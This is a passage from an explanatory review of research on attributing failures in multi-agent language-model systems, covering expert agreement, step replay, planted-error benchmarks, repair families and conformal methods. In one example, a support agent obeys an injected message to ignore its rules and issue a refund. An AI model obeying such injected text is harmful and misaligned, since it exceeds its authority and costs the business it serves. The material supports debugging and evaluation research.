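A model can also miss the labelled step because another step was just as good an answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs. Three experienced AI engineers independently reviewed every log and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by one engineer, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

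Some of the disagreement was about what the team should have been doing. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web before writing code sees a mistake, while another who thinks starting with code is fine does not. The analysts can't settle this from the log, because it records what the agents did, not which plan they should have followed.

Agreement was higher in TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from 220 failures. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Repair or Resample?* when they asked three annotators for the earliest step that a developer could act on. All three chose the same step in 74% of 536 failures.

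These figures conflict less than they seem, because the experts had different tasks. Suppose three experts agree on the worst step in a log, and each also marks one minor mistake that the others ignore. All three then marked only one of the four steps, or 25%. If we had asked each expert for only the worst step, they would have agreed completely. The annotators for TraceElephant had to give one answer, and they had a rule for choosing between an agent that makes a mistake and an agent that should have caught it. Agreement can be higher still on a coarser question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software benchmark into broad categories that separate the agent's failures from defects in the task, and they reached a kappa (a similar measure) of 0.929.

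MP-Bench shows that a list of everything that went wrong depends heavily on who writes it, but not that experts usually disagree about the main cause of a failure. The agreement on TraceElephant shows that people can apply a rule consistently. This is not a reason to prefer that rule, because annotators who always blamed the last agent to speak would also agree perfectly.

According to In and colleagues, language models did badly on Who&When because of its single labels, not because the models lacked ability. The researchers ran each model three times and compared its ranking of the steps with a ranking by the number of experts who had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. This test is fairer when several answers are reasonable, but unlike exact matching,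 it gives partial credit. Opus-5 did far better than GPT-4o on Who&When's unchanged labels, so ability must have been part of the problem.

Missing information also made attribution harder. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of the logs impossible to attribute reliably. Their main method found the right step 30% of the time on TraceElephant's full logs, and 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the team.

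### Rerunning from a chosen step

Besides reading the log, an investigator can restore the run to a given step, change something, and let the agents continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the run as a structural causal model and each change as an intervention. The investigator can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or swap the model. The simplest intervention is to have the same agent choose again from the same state. Because language models choose partly at random, the new choice may differ, so the investigator can repeat this many times to measure how often the failure still occurs.

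Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but that step only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

Suppose the agent gives in to such messages 30% of the time. If we redo the step that issues the refund, with the decision already made, the refund happens every time, so redoing that step has no effect. If we redo the decision, the rate of bad refunds falls from 100% to 30%. But if we redo the harmless step of looking up the order, the rate also falls to 30%, because the agent must then make the decision again. Any test that reruns the later steps has this confound, so an early step can look important just because an important step comes after it.

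Shah chooses the *latest* step at which redoing the choice still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. This correctly identifies the decision to refund. The rule is the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' convention, and in the museum example it could identify the checker where theirs identifies the searcher. It also can't find a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always obeyed such messages, redoing any step would lead to the same refund, so no step would have an effect. The investigator would have to edit the message to find the cause.

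The rule also names only one step when two were needed. Shah tested this with an artificial model in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Judging from the published figures, each goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redoing only the second lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although redoing everything lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. The Shapley value divides the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

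Encouragingly, the program recovered an answer that Shah knew in advance, but both tests used small artificial models. With real agents, the evidence so far shows that replay helps a little. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun TraceElephant's teams to check its tentative findings, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 logs.

### Keeping the later steps or redoing them

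We could avoid the confound by keeping the later steps as they were, but we would then be answering a different question, just as we are when we hold Bob's push fixed although he would otherwise make up for Ann's. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, compared the two approaches on an agent that answers questions through a series of searches. They changed one fact in the results of a chosen search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they knew where the error had started.

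Each method then repaired one search at a time, starting with the first, and stopped once the answer was correct. One method kept the results of the later searches, and the other made the agent search again from that point. The comparison was a language model that only read the log.

| Method | Located a fault in the first search (91 runs) | Located a fault in the second search (51 runs) |
|---|---|---|
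| Read the log | 43% | 49% |
| Repair one search and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one search and redo the later ones | 92% | 14% |

The same confound probably explains the 14%. When the fault is in the second search, rerunning everything after the first search also reruns the second. The false fact existed only in the recorded run, so the new search usually finds the true one. The answer is then correct, and the method wrongly attributes the fault to the first search. The high scores in the other column make both methods look better than they are, because both test the first search first.

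Keeping the later steps can also fail. If a false fact sends the agent looking for the wrong person, correcting it won't help while the later results are still about that person. In one run, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search, and the agent concluded that the sources did not name the president. Keeping the later steps identified the second search as the cause, redoing them identified the first, and the model that read the log chose the third.

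With only 51 runs, the difference between 59% and the log reader's 49% could easily be due to chance. All three methods also had the right answer to the question, which a developer investigating a live failure often doesn't have.

The best repair for a failed run also depends on which agent continues the run afterwards. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household. In one run, the change that helped the small model most was going to the fridge at the start. For a larger model taking over the run, the same action helped most at step 20, because the larger model would have succeeded from the start without it. Across 60 failures, the small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower with repairs chosen using the larger model than with repairs chosen using its own reruns. A step that is decisive for one agent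 may therefore no longer be decisive after developers upgrade the model.

### Lucky repairs and unfaithful replays

A changed run might have succeeded without the change, so its success does not prove that the change fixed the fault. Luan and colleagues reran each of their 536 failures from the beginning up to three times, with no hint about what had gone wrong, and 6.90% of them succeeded. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer first, or giving them a critic's comments, did no better (4.29% and 3.73%).

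Luck can also turn a success into a failure. When they repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even though they had set the model to its least random setting.

In one of the accidental repairs, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The original run failed because the web pages it had extracted did not contain the weather records. A rerun lacked them too, but the system guessed 30% from general historical patterns and the automatic grader accepted this, so the rerun passed even though nobody had repaired anything.

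Luan and colleagues did better by watching for specific symptoms, such as an agent repeating itself or ignoring an error message. When they found one, they restored the run to that step and gave the agent an instruction to address it. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt, while intervening once at a random step repaired 3.73%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. But we can't tell whether the gain came from choosing the right step or from the better instruction, because the method changed both.

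All these tests also assume that the restored run matches the original up to the point of change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) checked this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved and restored 24 states, then continued each run with a fixed program instead of a language model. The saved and restored states had identical digital fingerprints, yet the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

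The saved states did not include the position in the computer's stream of random numbers, so each restored run started the stream from the beginning instead of continuing where the original had left off. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, every restored run matched the original.

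Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who uses replay publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between the original run and a restored one in which nothing has been changed. They found no such rate reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. The precaution is sensible and takes little effort, but we don't know how often divergence between the runs has led to a wrong attribution. In their own test, the divergences never changed the final result.

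### Benchmarks with planted errors

When experts' labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, a benchmark builder can plant errors instead. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The procedure replays the first part of a successful run exactly, introduces an error at the next step, and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the builders kept only runs whose result changed from success to failure. The labels cover 18 kinds of error in 15 software frameworks.

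When an error is planted, we know for certain where it entered the run, which no expert can know for a natural failure. We are less certain that the error caused the failure, since runs can also fail by chance after that point. Pothuru and colleagues, who planted errors in a similar way, point out that measuring how often this happens requires a control in which the agent resumes with nothing changed. A planted error also does not settle who is responsible, because Chen and colleagues' rule would still blame a checker that later had the chance to catch it.

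Models find planted errors much more easily than natural ones. In *DeFA* (2026), simply going through the log one step at a time found the right step in 66% to 72% of the text cases, depending on the model. Planted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the failure. *BLADE* (2026) reports removing log data that revealed where the errors were.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found subtler clues. They trained a simple word-counting program to score each step without seeing the task or any other step. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, the program found 100% and 95% of the planted errors from the agent's written reasoning. In one of the errors, an agent declared a book ready to be placed when an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. A reader would have to compare the two steps to recognize the mistake, but the program found it from the wording of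 the later one.

In the first system, an even simpler clue was that the agent's reasoning stopped after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. This was a side effect of how the builders had planted the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without such training. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of models without this training fell by at most 9 points, so they had not been relying on where the reasoning stopped.

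Xu and Gao found other problems in two more benchmarks. In AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with natural ones, a program that read only the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The program scored 66% on the planted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on the natural ones, compared with 55%, so a different mixture would have put one of them ahead. In Aegis, which asks for all the agents at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, the scores were 1.5% and 20.7%.

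Planted errors can still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on labels from planted errors and replays, and the model scored up to 18% higher than much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When, where the failures are natural. But a method that scores well on planted errors also needs to be tested on natural ones.

### Answers with more than one step

Every method so far has to name a single step or give each step a score. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, argue that this hides something a developer needs to know. Suppose that messages *u* and *v* are both wrong. It may be necessary to correct both of them, or correcting either may be enough. They propose reporting the *minimal repair family*, which is every set of corrections that makes the run succeed and contains nothing superfluous. The two cases are then

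both needed: {{*u*, *v*}}
either suffices: {{*u*}, {*v*}}

The cart example includes both cases. With the glass at the first mark, both Ann and Bob would have had to stand idle to save it, so the family is {{Ann, Bob}}. With the glass at the third mark, either could have saved it alone by standing idle, so the family is {{Ann}, {Bob}}. Ann and Bob each have a Shapley value of one half in both cases, so the values alone can't show whether one or both needed to stop pushing.

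The method first uses a graph of which messages fed into which to discard those that could not have affected the result. It then tries the remaining corrections one at a time, then in pairs, skipping any pair that contains a correction that worked by itself. In 90 artificial cases it found the exact family every time, with an average of 25 reruns instead of the 56 that an exhaustive search needed. It also succeeded in all 24 cases with a small team of real language models doing arithmetic. Correcting one message at a time failed in every case that needed two corrections. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values found the exact family in only a third of the artificial cases, because it always proposes two corrections even when one is enough.

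The perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the errors and kept clean copies of the messages, whereas a developer facing a natural failure would first have to write the corrections. The method combines at most two corrections and excludes pairs in which one message led to the other, which must be common in real teams. It also needs an accurate graph. When the researchers hid a tenth of the links, it found the exact family in only 55% of cases.

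A set of steps can also express uncertainty about which single step is the labelled one. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, use *conformal prediction* to select a continuous stretch of the log that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The stretch has to be continuous so that a developer, or the team itself, can go back to just before it and restart.

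The method needs logs of failed runs in which somebody has labelled the decisive error, and any model that can score how likely a stretch of a log is to contain that error. A cut-off on these scores determines how much of a log to keep, and a higher cut-off keeps more. For each labelled log, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would have kept the labelled step. With 99 labelled logs and a target of 90%, it applies the 90th lowest of these cut-offs to new logs.

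A new log also has a lowest cut-off that would keep its decisive error, although nobody knows it yet. If the new log is of the same kind as the others, its cut-off is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90, so that the method keeps the right step, is therefore 90%. In general, with *n* labelled logs and a permitted error rate *α*,

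1 − *α* ≤ P(the stretch contains the decisive error) < 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

This holds however bad the scoring model is, but a bad model produces longer stretches. A stretch that covers the entire log is always right but doesn't narrow the search.

The 90% guarantee is an average over many logs, so the rate may be lower for the hardest ones. It also requires that the new log and the labelled ones be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. A developer who replaces the model or reorganises the team may break this condition and need new labels. The result also depends on the annotators' convention for assigning blame. If they always blamed the earliest decisive error, the stretch for the museum run will probably contain the searcher's mistake, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the checker's.

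Feng and colleagues assume that each log has one decisive error, though they note that small errors can add up in practice. Their conformal sets therefore mean something different from a repair family. If a conformal set covers steps 4 to 7, the labelled error is probably at one of those steps, and better evidence could narrow the set. If a repair family is {{4}, {7}}, correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so both steps would remain valid answers even with more evidence.
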